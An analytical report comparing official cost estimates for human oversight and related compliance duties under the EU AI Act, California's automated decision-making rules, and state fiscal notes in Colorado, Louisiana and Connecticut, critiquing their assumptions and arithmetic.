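No EU body appears to have published a new estimate of the cost of oversight since 2021. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and calculated the expected savings. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reused the 2021 figures for documentation and information duties, but did not re-estimate the cost of oversight in those calculations. The Commission had little need to do so, since the proposal did not change deployers' duty to assign trained and competent staff.

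Elsewhere in the document, officials priced a different task using a more recent wage of €40 an hour, rounded up from the 2020 average labour cost of €37.19 in the same sector that the study had used. At €40, the study's 227 hours of work and €500 of software would cost €9,580, or 23% more than the original figure. The number of hours matters more, since assuming a fifth of a post instead of a tenth would raise the original figure by 82%, even at the old wage.

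The European Commission did estimate, for the first time, the cost of a related duty, which requires firms to ensure their staff know enough about AI. It put the extra cost at up to €1,000 per company a year. The 2021 assessment couldn't cover this duty because Parliament and the member states added it to the Commission's proposal later. The estimate covers AI training in general, not the time that trained staff then spend on oversight.

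A higher official figure may exist. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for each high-risk system already subject to product safety rules, but it doesn't name the Commission document or give a separate amount for oversight.

Official figures for actual spending will take longer. The European Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, eight years after it published the €7,764 estimate.

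## How the EU scaled its figures up to the whole economy

In April 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act would cost providers of high-risk systems between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. Three months later, a US think tank put the cost at €31 billion over five years. Both figures are based on the same table by Renda and colleagues, which gives the estimated cost of meeting five requirements for a reference system worth €170,000.

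| Requirement | Cost per system | Included in the Commission's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, treated as a cost to deployers |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, treated as normal business practice |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

The full €29,277 a year is 17% of the system's value, and human oversight makes up just over a quarter of it.

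### From one system to the European market

Renda and colleagues converted the €170,000 from $200,000, the middle of a price range they found on the websites of marketing and software firms. They considered the exact value unimportant because they only needed compliance costs as a percentage of it. That works if compliance costs would have been proportionally lower for a cheaper reference system. But many of the costs were calculated from standard times for office tasks, which don't depend on the price of software. If the tasks had been the same but the reference system had been worth €85,000, compliance would have cost 34% of the system's value, and every total for the EU would have doubled.

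To estimate the size of the market, the team took two commercial forecasts of global AI spending and assumed that the EU would account for 22%. This gave €66.3 billion or €31.7 billion for 2025, depending on the forecast. The team thought the higher figure more likely because it came from the newer forecast. Dividing €66.3 billion by €170,000 gives about 390,000 systems, which at €29,277 each would cost €11.4 billion.

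The team then deducted the business-as-usual share. It had no data on what firms in each industry already did to control their AI systems, so it based the deduction on a ranking of 17 industries by how intensively they used data. The IT industry got the maximum deduction of 50%, and transport got 5.6%. Heavy use of data may suggest that a firm keeps good records, but it is weak evidence that anyone there has the time and authority to overrule an AI system.

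Across all industries, this method gave a deduction of only 9% for 2020. The team raised it to 36% for 2025 by assuming that other industries would catch up with IT as they became familiar with the rules. Practice probably makes compliance cheaper, but learning to comply faster is not business as usual, because firms would not need to learn this without the law.

### How the Commission reached a lower total

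Officials at the European Commission followed the same steps with a shorter list of costs:

| Step, for 2025 | Renda and colleagues, higher forecast | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per system | €29,277 | About €10,000 |
| After deducting business as usual | €18,629 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Share of the system's value | 11% | 4–5% |
| EU spending on AI | €66.3 billion | €65 billion |
| Cost if the rules covered all systems | €7.3 billion | About €3 billion |
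| Share of systems that are high-risk | 10% | 5–15% |
| Cost for high-risk systems | €726 million | €100–500 million |

The Commission rounded some figures loosely, which raised its estimate. Its €6,000 to €7,000 is 3.5% to 4.1% of €170,000, and using these more exact percentages gives €115 million to €401 million. The Commission also raised the estimate by using the top of its range for AI spending, which started at €30 billion.

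Leaving out two of the five requirements had a much larger effect in the other direction. With all five requirements and the same one-third deduction, the range would have been about €373 million to €1.1 billion.

The Commission left out the cost of the robustness and accuracy requirement because firms have to make sure their products work anyway. That reasoning is plausible for basic accuracy tests, but almost half of the €10,733 was for outside security testing, in which specialists try to break into or mislead the system. Many small firms may not buy such testing unless the law requires it. Renda and colleagues capped the business-as-usual share at 50%, but the Commission in effect assumed 100% for this requirement.

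The European Commission also argued that the true cost would be lower than its estimate, because firms with high-risk products face a sceptical public and would take extra care even without a law. It did not allow for the possibility that high-risk products need more work than average ones.

### Adding human oversight to the total

Under its table of EU-wide totals, the European Commission noted that they exclude the costs of human oversight, which "accrue to the user, not the AI supplier". That does not explain the omission, because a regulatory impact assessment is supposed to cover the whole economy, including deployers. The Commission had already estimated that a deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on oversight, and could have multiplied that by the number of systems.

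Dividing spending of €65 billion by €170,000 per system gives about 382,000 systems. If 5% to 15% of them are high-risk, there are 19,000 to 57,000 high-risk systems. With one deployer for each system, oversight would cost between €96 million (the smaller number at €5,000 each) and €459 million (the larger at €8,000 each). Including oversight would therefore have roughly doubled the published total.

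This estimate is only an illustration, and it assumes one deployer per system, which may be far too few. If the typical €170,000 in sales came from ten customers paying €17,000 each, oversight would cost ten times as much, or €956 million to €4.6 billion a year. The cost could also be lower, because some deployers already have staff doing this work and the Commission expected that some uses would need no oversight. Applying the Commission's one-third deduction to oversight would reduce the original range to between €64 million and €306 million.

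Oversight also continues for as long as a deployer uses the system, but the 382,000 systems cover only one year's spending. The draft cost tables attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) list the €6,000 to €7,000 for providers as a one-off cost and the €5,000 to €8,000 for oversight as a recurring one. If deployers kept each system for five years and bought the same number every year, they would eventually oversee five years' worth of systems at once, at an annual cost of €478 million to €2.3 billion.

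### Outside assessments

Providers must also show that their systems comply. For most high-risk systems, the Commission proposed that providers check this themselves. It required outside assessment only for AI in products that already needed it, such as some medical devices, and for remote biometric identification in public places. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products.

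The European Commission expected an outside assessor, called a notified body, to spend one to two and a half days reading the documentation for each product, which would cost €3,000 to €7,500. It rounded this to 2% to 5% of a system's value. At that rate, assessing every AI system in the EU would cost €1 billion to €3 billion, and assessing only the 5% that the Commission thought would need an outside assessor would cost around €100 million.

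For the same year, Renda and colleagues estimated €727 million. Some of the gap comes from scope, because they did most of their work before the proposal existed and assumed that every high-risk system would need an outside assessment. They also priced a much more thorough assessment, with about 50 hours of reading, testing and auditing. The notified body would charge €18,200 for this, or €14,400 if it was already testing the product under another law. At those fees, assessing even the Commission's 5% of systems would cost €275 million to €348 million. Similar schemes have cost more per product. A basic French security certificate for IT products cost €25,000 to €35,000, and a Dutch one averaged €40,000.

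Assessing human oversight takes six of the 50 hours, two for reading and four for testing. An assessor could use that time to check that a stop button works and that the instructions make sense. But the assessment happens before the product goes on sale, so it can't show whether a deployer's staff will notice wrong decisions. An experienced manager told the team that a complex system could take two or three times as long to assess.

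### Quality management systems

The largest costs in the study are for the quality management system, and none of them are in the Commission's EU-wide totals. Renda and colleagues estimated them for a firm of 100 employees with one product:

| Item | New quality management system | Upgrade of an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Outside audit of the procedures | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
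| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Staff training and written evidence | €4,800 | €4,270 |
| Documentation and outside review of one product | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
| One-off total | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Maintenance per year | €71,400 | €71,400 |

(In the original table, the headings of the two columns appear to be the wrong way round.)

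These figures came from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who based them on the EU's rules for medical devices. The team showed them to specialists at a workshop, and six of the 11 who responded thought they were the most realistic. Medical devices are among the most strictly regulated products in Europe, so the figures may be high for a firm that sells hiring software. The yearly maintenance cost is also doubtful for firms that already have a quality management system, because the team counted the full €71,400 for them even though it wrote that they would bear most of this cost anyway.

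In the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left these costs out because most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems, and that including the costs would be "misleading". The foundation is a think tank whose Center for Data Innovation produced the €31 billion estimate.

The staff's argument that firms already have a quality management system is strongest for makers of medical devices, who need one to sell their products. For firms selling remote biometric identification, the European Commission could only presume that they had one, reasoning that customers wouldn't risk their reputation on a poorly controlled product. The argument is weaker still for software used in hiring, lending or education, because many of the providers had never sold a regulated product before.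 These providers can check their own compliance, but as CEPS pointed out, the proposal required providers of high-risk systems generally to have a quality management system.

The EU-wide estimate would be much higher if even a small number of firms had to set up a quality management system from nothing. A new system costs a firm of 100 people €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year, including maintenance and the assessment of one product. If 1,000 firms of that size needed one, they would spend €264 million to €401 million, about as much as the Commission estimated for all high-risk systems in the EU.

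### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, discussed a first draft of the impact assessment on 16 December 2020, before the proposal was published. It gave the draft a negative opinion, so officials had to revise and resubmit it. Most of its objections concerned the content of the proposal, such as how officials had chosen the list of high-risk systems. But it also found that the draft didn't clearly show how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market.

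Officials submitted a new version in February 2021, and this time the Board gave a positive opinion. Its one complaint was that officials had neither clearly justified their cost figures nor said where the figures came from. It asked them to discuss in detail where and why their costs differed from those in the supporting study.

The published European Commission assessment partly met this request. It named the study as its source and explained why it left out robustness and accuracy and why it assigned oversight to deployers. The only reason it gave for the 5% to 15% share was that high-risk uses would be based on "exceptional circumstances". Officials acknowledged that they couldn't estimate the cost precisely until legislators had decided which uses were high-risk.

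The tables attached to the Board's opinion give no figures for benefits. Officials classed the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". Readers could therefore argue about whether the law cost millions or billions, but they had no estimate of its benefits to compare with either figure.

### The €31 billion estimate

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a summary of his Center for Data Innovation report, Mueller predicted that costs would reach €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. According to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the estimate left out harms the Center considered impossible to quantify, such as discouraged investment and entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

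The highest of the study's yearly projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, which is almost certainly where the headline came from. Those projections apply the full €29,277 to every AI system in the EU, with no deduction for existing practice. In its reply, CEPS objected to both assumptions, since the main duties applied only to high-risk systems and many firms already met some of the requirements. The study's own numbers show how much each assumption matters:

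| Assumptions for 2021–2025, higher market forecast | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| All systems, no deduction | €31.3 billion |
| 35% of systems, no deduction | €11.0 billion |
| 10% of systems, no deduction | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of systems, with deduction | €2.4 billion |
| 10% of systems, with deduction, plus outside assessments | €4.4 billion |

When Tech Monitor put the Commission's criticism to Mueller, he answered that the sectors containing high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy and that the Commission's assumption of 10% was arbitrary. But even at 35%, his method gives €11 billion, so his reply doesn't justify the headline figure. The five years also include 2021, when the law was only a proposal.

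CEPS was also right about the sectors, because the proposal listed particular high-risk uses, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but timetabling software would not be high-risk just because a university uses it.

Mueller had a better case on small firms. CEPS wrote that its original numbers were "actually different" from his €400,000 and suggested that he had added €330,000 for setting up a quality management system to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. But Renda and colleagues had done the same addition and published a first-year cost of up to €401,450. The real problem was that the Center, according to Tech Monitor, applied the figure to firms with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, while the study's range for a firm of 50 was €216,000 to €319,000. Even that is a serious expense for such a firm, and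 the study warned that the upfront cost could be a barrier to entry.

Another dispute was about business as usual, meaning what firms would do without the law. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that firms had to make their systems robust and accurate anyway if they wanted to sell them. Mueller replied that, if so, the law was hardly necessary. The official answered that safety and fundamental rights couldn't depend on the good will of companies. Both points can hold if most firms are careful and a few are not, because the law would then cost little on average and still change how the careless ones behave. But if firms already do all the accuracy testing that the law requires, the estimate of benefits should also exclude the accuracy that results.

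The €400,000 figure had been a maximum, but a member of the European Parliament soon cited it as a minimum. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022) asked for a substitute assessment and wrote that a quality management system would cost "at least €400,000" and take 40% of the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm. The percentage assumes a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, and it applies only to the first year. After that, maintenance of €71,400 would take about 7% of profits.

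The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had complained that the draft didn't make the size of the costs clear, but Voss wrote that the Board had rejected the draft for predicting high costs. Other parts of the request were better founded. Voss asked why the assessment left out external legal advice, which Renda and colleagues had excluded from their compliance costs because fees varied so much. Voss also repeated the specialists' objection to the €32 hourly wage.

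### How many systems are high-risk

All these totals depend on the share of systems that count as high-risk. Under the Commission's other assumptions, each additional percentage point adds about €30 million to providers' costs and €19 million to €31 million a year to the cost of oversight. At 35%, providers would pay about €1 billion, and deployers would pay €669 million to €1.1 billion a year for oversight.

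The Commission's 5% to 15% is a share of AI applications, while Mueller's 35% is a share of economic output. The formula multiplies the percentage by €65 billion of AI spending, so the percentage should be a share of spending. Renda and colleagues treated the share of applications as a share of spending by assuming that high-risk systems cost the same as others. If high-risk systems made up 10% of all systems but cost twice as much as others, they would account for 18% of spending, and the estimate would be about 80% higher.

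Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the actual share was unknown and would depend partly on how firms responded to the law. Some firms they interviewed said they might avoid making regulated systems. If many did, the measured cost of compliance would fall, but losing those products could itself be a cost, or a benefit if the products would have done harm.

The forecasts are also for 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. An estimate for the first full year of the rules would need a new figure for AI spending, and the total would change in proportion to it.

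## How California priced its rules on automated decisions

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules for firms that use automated decision-making technology in a "significant decision", such as refusing someone a loan, a job or medical treatment. A firm would have to let people opt out of the technology, unless it let them appeal the decision to a qualified human decision-maker. The official estimate put the first-year cost of these rules at $835 million, but left out pay for the people who would hear the appeals.

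The figure comes from the August 2024 assessment by Behnke and colleagues. Most of them worked for Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy that had also estimated the cost of the state's earlier privacy law. Besides the ADMT rules, the assessment covered the agency's proposals for yearly cybersecurity audits, written assessments of the risks of processing personal data, and updates to existing privacy rules.

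### Counting the firms

California's privacy law covers a firm that meets any one of three tests. It has revenue above about $28 million a year, it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. No database lists these firms, so Behnke and colleagues built up the number from three groups:

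- 24,667 firms with enough revenue, estimated from payroll data
- 27,159 smaller firms in industries, such as retail and information services, where a firm could plausibly handle that much data
- 500 registered data brokers

The total is 52,326 firms. The team assumed that every firm in the second group handled the data of 100,000 people, and acknowledged that this probably counted far too many firms. If no firm with fewer than five employees handles that much data, the total falls to about 31,000.

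The team had no data on how many covered firms used ADMT for the purposes in the rules, so it calculated the cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of them did and averaged the three results. This is the same as assuming that 58% of covered firms, or about 30,500, used it for those purposes. The average gives the extreme case, in which every covered firm did, the same weight as the other two.

### Hours and wages

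For the ADMT rules, the team assumed that a firm would need about a quarter of a year to comply, at four to six hours a day for 60 working days. It priced all of this time at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, which gives $21,874 to $32,810 per firm. With the midpoint of 300 hours, the calculation is:

30,524 firms × 300 hours × $91.14 = $835 million

The team estimated the ADMT hours from its own reading of the rules and from the hours industry experts had estimated for audits and risk assessments. It expected firms to reuse existing systems, such as the web forms people use to opt out of the sale of their data.

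The team estimated that a risk assessment would cost each firm $6,768, based on 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, the average wage of clerical staff, compliance officers and lawyers. It noted that a complete assessment usually takes several people months. But it counted only the time for organising and recording the information, because laws against unfair business practices already "implicitly" require firms to weigh an activity's benefits against its harms. The team assumed that every firm already complied with these laws, although a firm that had never done this weighing would pay much more than $6,768. It also priced only one assessment per firm, although some firms would need several.

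The team expected costs in later years to be 15% to 30% of the first-year figure for everything except the updates to existing rules, which it treated as a one-time cost.

| Part of the package | First-year cost | Share of total | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.05 billion | 59% | $308–615 million |
| ADMT rules | $835 million | 24% | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | 11% | None |
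| Risk assessments | $207 million | 6% | $31–62 million |
| Total | $3.5 billion | 100% | $464–927 million |

The ADMT rules therefore account for less than a quarter of the $3.5 billion.

### The missing price of a human appeal

Behnke and colleagues listed the provisions of the opt-out rule that they expected to cost money. These included two ways to submit a request, a confirmation that the firm had processed it, and a 15-day deadline to stop using the technology on the requester's data. The provision that allows a human appeal isn't on the list. They mention appeals only under the cost of notices, because a firm that relies on appeals must tell people how to make one.

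Leaving out the appeal could be reasonable, because it is optional. A firm would choose it only if it were cheaper than the opt-out, so the cost of the opt-out would be an upper limit. But the estimate also omits what is probably the main cost of the opt-out. When a loan applicant opts out of automated scoring, the bank has to assess the application some other way, and the 300 hours pay only for developers. (For hiring and assigning work, firms could avoid both the opt-out and the appeal by checking that the technology worked and didn't discriminate.)

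Elsewhere in the assessment, the team did price the time people spend on individual cases. It expected about 350 consumers a year to complain to the privacy agency and allowed a government lawyer 1.5 hours for each letter, at about $126 an hour, for a total of $66,035 a year. The same method would work for appeals. If each of the 30,500 firms heard 100 appeals a year, and a compliance officer spent 45 minutes on each at the assessment's wage of $42.67 an hour, the appeals would cost $98 million a year. That is between 39% and 78% of the official yearly estimate for all the ADMT rules after the first year.

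### From $3.5 billion to 98,000 jobs

The team then entered the direct costs and benefits into a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations describing how California's industries, households and governments trade. The model finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, so a cost in one industry also affects its suppliers, workers and customers. The team estimated the rules' effect by running the model with and without them for each year from 2027 to 2036.

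In 2027, the $3.5 billion in direct costs reduced investment by $31 billion, output by $50 billion and employment by 98,000 full-time jobs. Output includes sales between firms. Gross state product, which avoids counting the same goods twice, fell by $27 billion.

The team reasons that investment depends on profit. For a firm with $100 million in sales and $5 million in profit, a $1 million compliance cost is 1% of sales but 20% of profit. The firm invests less, its suppliers lose orders, and their workers have less to spend.

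Even so, the effect looks too large. Investment falls by almost $9 for every dollar of direct cost, and one job disappears for every $36,000 of compliance spending, even though most of that spending pays developers, auditors and lawyers. One possible reason is that firms in the model assume current conditions will continue, so they may react to a mostly one-off cost as if they had to pay it every year. The team didn't run the model for the ADMT rules alone, so it is unclear how many of the 98,000 lost jobs are due to those rules.

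The result later reverses because costs fall after the first year while the estimated benefits keep growing. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* projects that by 2030, yearly costs will fall to $800 million and benefits will rise from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $5.1 billion. Benefits then reach $66.3 billion by 2036. Employment takes longer to recover from the lost investment, with a projected loss that peaks at 126,000 jobs in 2030 and becomes a gain of 241,000 by 2036.

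All of these benefits come from preventing cybercrime. The team assumed that audits and risk assessments would reduce losses from seven types of cybercrime by 12.6%. It also described benefits of the ADMT rules, such as less discrimination in hiring, but had no data to value them in dollars. The model therefore includes only the costs of the ADMT rules, so deleting them would improve its result.

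### Weaker and stronger alternatives

State guidelines require agencies to compare a proposal with at least two alternatives if possible. Behnke and colleagues estimated that direct costs would be 31% lower under a weaker package and 83% higher under a stronger one.

| | Weaker | Proposed | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with ADMT duties | 10,465–41,861 | 13,082–52,326 | 52,326 |
| Hours per firm for ADMT duties | 300 | 300 | 375–600 |
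| First-year cost of ADMT rules | $286 million–1.1 billion | $358 million–1.4 billion | $1.8–2.9 billion |
| First-year cost of whole package | About $2.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Benefits in 2036 | $21.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $66.3 billion |

The weaker package left out profiling for behavioural advertising, and the team thought this would free a fifth of firms from ADMT duties. For the stronger package, the team assumed that every covered firm would have these duties and would need 25%, 50% or 100% more hours, again without data. Neither calculation varies the number of appeals or the time a reviewer spends on each case, so the comparison can't be used to choose between stricter and looser forms of human review.

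The comparison of benefits is also misleading. The team averaged three versions of the weaker package. One version excused only 500 of 25,167 firms from cybersecurity audits, yet its estimated benefits in 2036 were about $32 billion, less than half those of the proposed package. This is because the team counted benefits from all 52,326 firms that would carry out audits, risk assessments or both under the proposed package, but only from firms that would carry out audits under the weaker one. Yet 98% of the risk assessments would still go ahead under the weaker package. The stronger package covers the same 52,326 firms as the proposed one, so it couldn't produce any extra benefit under this method.

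### Objections to the method

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business group, asked two consultants to review the assessment. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, noticed that it left out the human work. They said firms would have to handle opt-out requests, answer questions about decisions, and create and run a non-automated process for every decision the rules covered. They called these ongoing costs "much larger" than the programming costs but didn't estimate them. The costs would depend on how many people opted out.

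They also objected that the hourly wages excluded payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions. Adding 30% for these would raise the first-year total by more than $1 billion, and the ADMT share from $835 million to about $1.1 billion. The objection is sound because employers have to pay these costs for any extra staff.

A third objection was that the assessment ignored tens of thousands of firms that sell to Californians from other states. Genest and Williams thought including them could add several billion dollars to the estimate. Behnke and colleagues had excluded them because they understood state law to require counting only the effects on businesses with a physical presence in California. But Californians could bear some of the cost if those firms raised prices or stopped selling to them.

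The most serious error was in the estimated benefits. Behnke and colleagues projected cybercrime losses by dividing the total percentage growth in past losses by the number of years, then compounding the result. If losses rise from $100 to $400 in two years, total growth is 300%, and this method gives 150% a year. Compounding at that rate produces $625 after two years, not $400. For corporate data breaches, the method gave growth of 66% a year, while Genest and Williams calculated 30%. Over the 13 years to 2036, losses would grow more than 700-fold at 66% a year and about 30-fold at 30%.

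Correcting the rates cut projected losses to California businesses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. Behnke and colleagues had multiplied losses by five to allow for unreported crime and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. Applying the same steps to the corrected figure gives benefits of $5.8 billion in 2036, less than a tenth of the original estimate.

This would remove most of the later growth in jobs, but $5.8 billion is still far more than the roughly $464 million in direct costs that year. Genest and Williams concluded that the rules would cause a substantial net loss. These figures alone don't show that, so their conclusion also depends on costs they didn't quantify and on their argument that the 12.6% lacked good evidence.

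They also objected that Behnke and colleagues assumed existing law already required most of the work on risk assessments when estimating costs, but credited the new rules with large savings when estimating benefits. The EU's treatment of accuracy testing raised the same problem.

The California Department of Finance (2024), the state's own reviewer, had fewer complaints. It wrote in its letter that it "generally concurs with the methodology" but questioned several of the model's results. It asked why investment would be nearly 36% higher by 2036, and pointed out that the percentages for tax revenue implied a state budget of roughly $2 trillion. It didn't question the hours, the wages or the missing cost of appeals.

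CalChamber's own submission, *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), repeated that the estimated costs were too low but mostly addressed the scope of the rules. It argued that a decision isn't automated if a person can overturn it. Under that definition, a firm could avoid the rules by giving one employee the ability to override decisions, even if the employee never used it. CalChamber also wanted the agency to leave wider regulation of automated decisions to elected legislators, who have since considered two bills on the subject, SB 7 and AB 1018.

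### The narrower rules of 2025

In April 2025 the agency's board told its staff to narrow the ADMT rules, and the agency published a revised text on 9 May. The earlier draft covered technology that made a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it. The revised definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The draft could have applied to a computer-generated credit score that a loan officer considers along with other evidence before deciding, but the final rules generally don't.

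The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed duties, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). It dropped "extensive profiling", which had included profiling for behavioural advertising, as a reason for a risk assessment. It also deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the list of safeguards in a risk assessment. The board adopted the revised text on 24 July 2025 without further substantive changes.

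The agency expected the revision to cut firms' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, and the cost of the ADMT rules by 83%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The estimated ten-year total fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The agency attributed the drop to the narrower scope, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

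Combining these figures with the 2024 assessment gives a rough breakdown of the first-year saving:

| Change | Type of change | Approximate first-year saving |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower ADMT rules | Mostly scope | $690 million |
| Larger firms start cybersecurity audits first | Timing | Up to $980 million |
| Firms need not mark data whose accuracy a consumer disputes | Duty | $50 million |
| Firms need not tell consumers where to complain | Duty | $1.5 million |
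| All other changes | Mixed | $530 million or more |

The ADMT figure is 83% of $835 million. The audit figure assumes that only firms with revenue above $100 million would pay for an audit in the first year. Behnke and colleagues had estimated that this would cost about $1.07 billion instead of $2.05 billion. The ADMT rules account for less than a third of the saving, although they received most of the attention. Much of the rest may be costs that are only delayed, since smaller firms have until 2029 or 2030 to complete their first audit. This would help explain why costs fell by 64% in the first year but by only 50% over ten years.

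After the 83% cut, the ADMT rules would cost about $142 million in the first year. If the agency still assumed 300 hours per firm at the same wage, that total would correspond to about 5,200 firms, or about 10% of those covered, compared with 58% in the original estimate. If it also assumed fewer hours per firm, more firms would still have ADMT duties.

A lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean firms will spend less on human review. A bank whose staff make every lending decision, using software only as an aid, is outside the ADMT rules and adds nothing to the estimate, but it still has to pay those staff. If it hired them to avoid the rules, its spending would rise while the estimate fell.

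The agency's final cost form also has figures that don't fit together. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, compares the adopted rules with the two alternatives over ten years:

| | Cost | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Less stringent alternative | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Adopted rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| More stringent alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

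In the agency's estimates, the adopted rules cost less than the supposedly weaker alternative and bring 52% more benefits than the stronger one. This is probably because the agency updated the figures for its own rules but kept the 2024 figures for the alternatives. The $186 billion figure is ten times the $18.6 billion average yearly benefit in the original assessment.

The agency also doesn't seem to have corrected the growth rates for cybercrime. The form shows benefits rising from $1.0 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, an average increase of 69% a year. Some of this increase is because the audits start gradually, but the highest growth rate that Genest and Williams calculated for any of the seven crimes was about 30%. The form still lists 52,326 firms, which suggests that the agency didn't add those based outside California either.

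On the form, the estimated job loss for 2028 is 92,000, only 6% below the 98,000 originally predicted for the first year, even though the estimate of direct first-year costs had fallen by almost two-thirds.

The privacy group EPIC (2025) called the adopted rules "significantly watered down". The official figures don't measure what consumers lost, because the agency never put a dollar value on the benefits of the ADMT rules. Firms can still offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out, but the final cost form has no separate figure for appeals. Firms must comply with the ADMT rules from 1 January 2027.

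## What state fiscal notes count and leave out

California's assessment tried to add up what firms would spend, whereas fiscal notes cover only public money. The analysts who write fiscal notes rely on estimates from the agencies that will do the work. Analysts can accept an agency's estimate, reduce it or set it aside, and that choice can affect the published figure more than anything in the bill.

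### How an agency's request becomes an official figure

Colorado's 2026 act on automated decision-making technology, SB 26-189, had two official cost estimates in three days. On 4 May, Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated $120,596, nearly all of it for 0.8 FTE of a government lawyer to consult the public and write rules. They called the figure preliminary because they had little time. By the next day, the Department of Law had lowered its estimate of the workload, according to Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *SB26-189 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). The revised note of 6 May gives a final cost of $56,286, which is 53% lower, and 0.4 FTE. A committee had also amended the bill, but the budget staff and the fiscal analysts agreed that the amendments didn't affect the cost. The lawyer's task stayed the same, and both versions of the note describe the rulemaking as "expected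 to be extensive".

Louisiana's House Bill 638 would require employers to tell workers when an automated system helps make decisions about them, let them correct their data, and give them an appeal with a human review. It would also bar employers from letting a system alone decide to discipline or dismiss someone. Louisiana Works, the state labour agency that would enforce the law, asked for 16 new posts and $2,563,887 in the first year. In the Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note On HB 638* (2026), analysts published this request but wrote that they "cannot corroborate" that the bill would require these resources, although they agreed that the agency would have more work. Their summary table shows "INCREASE" instead of a dollar amount for this spending in each of the five years.

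When Colorado's analysts disagree with an agency's estimate, they leave it out of the fiscal note's total and report it near the end of the note, under the heading "Departmental Difference".

### Enforcement staff

Most of the money in the Louisiana estimate would pay for people who check on employers:

| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| 10 compliance investigators | $1,243,151 |
| 2 lawyers | $360,219 |
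| 2 information systems auditors | $298,777 |
| 1 investigators' supervisor | $135,740 |
| 1 administrative specialist | $117,000 |
| 10 vehicles | $300,000 |
| Laptops, software, travel and publicity | $109,000 |
| Total | $2,563,887 |

After the first year, the agency would need no more vehicles or laptops, and the cost would fall to about $2.3 million, then rise by 2% a year. The five-year total is $11.9 million. Penalties would be unlikely to cover these costs. At $500 per violation, the agency would have to collect more than 4,500 a year to meet its running costs, or about 450 for each investigator.

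The estimate doesn't include how many complaints to expect or how many hours each would take to investigate, so nobody can tell whether ten investigators are too many or too few. The fiscal office had nothing to check the figure against, so it had little choice but to disclaim it.

A worker's appeal would go first to the employer, not to any of the 16 employees, and the employer would pay for hearing it. Louisiana Works said it lacked staff who could judge whether employers' decisions were accurate, fair and lawful, so its investigators might later re-examine some of the same decisions. The note's heading also names the civil service and local municipalities, which suggests that the bill would affect public employers too. If so, their managers would have to hear appeals from their own workers, but the analysts gave no amount for the managers' time and entered $0 for local spending.

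Connecticut's SB 435 also concerns automated decisions about employees, but private auditors would do much of the checking. They would test employers' systems for bias, while the state's Department of Labor approved the auditors, kept a register of them, and approved employers' plans to correct any problems. The costs in Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026), with employee benefits added to each item, are:

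| What the state would do | 2026–27 | 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve auditors and employers' corrections (three posts) | $323,920 | $423,892 |
| List and assess the AI that state agencies use (two posts, IT changes and bias assessments) | $514,840 | $514,840 |
| Ask people claiming unemployment benefits whether AI cost them their job | $50,000 | – |
| Total | $888,760 | $938,732 |

The first-year cost of approving auditors is lower because it covers only part of the year. More than half of the total is for the state's own AI systems. The analysts expected the bill's duties on employers to have no fiscal impact. That is correct under the rules for fiscal notes, because private firms would pay the auditors.

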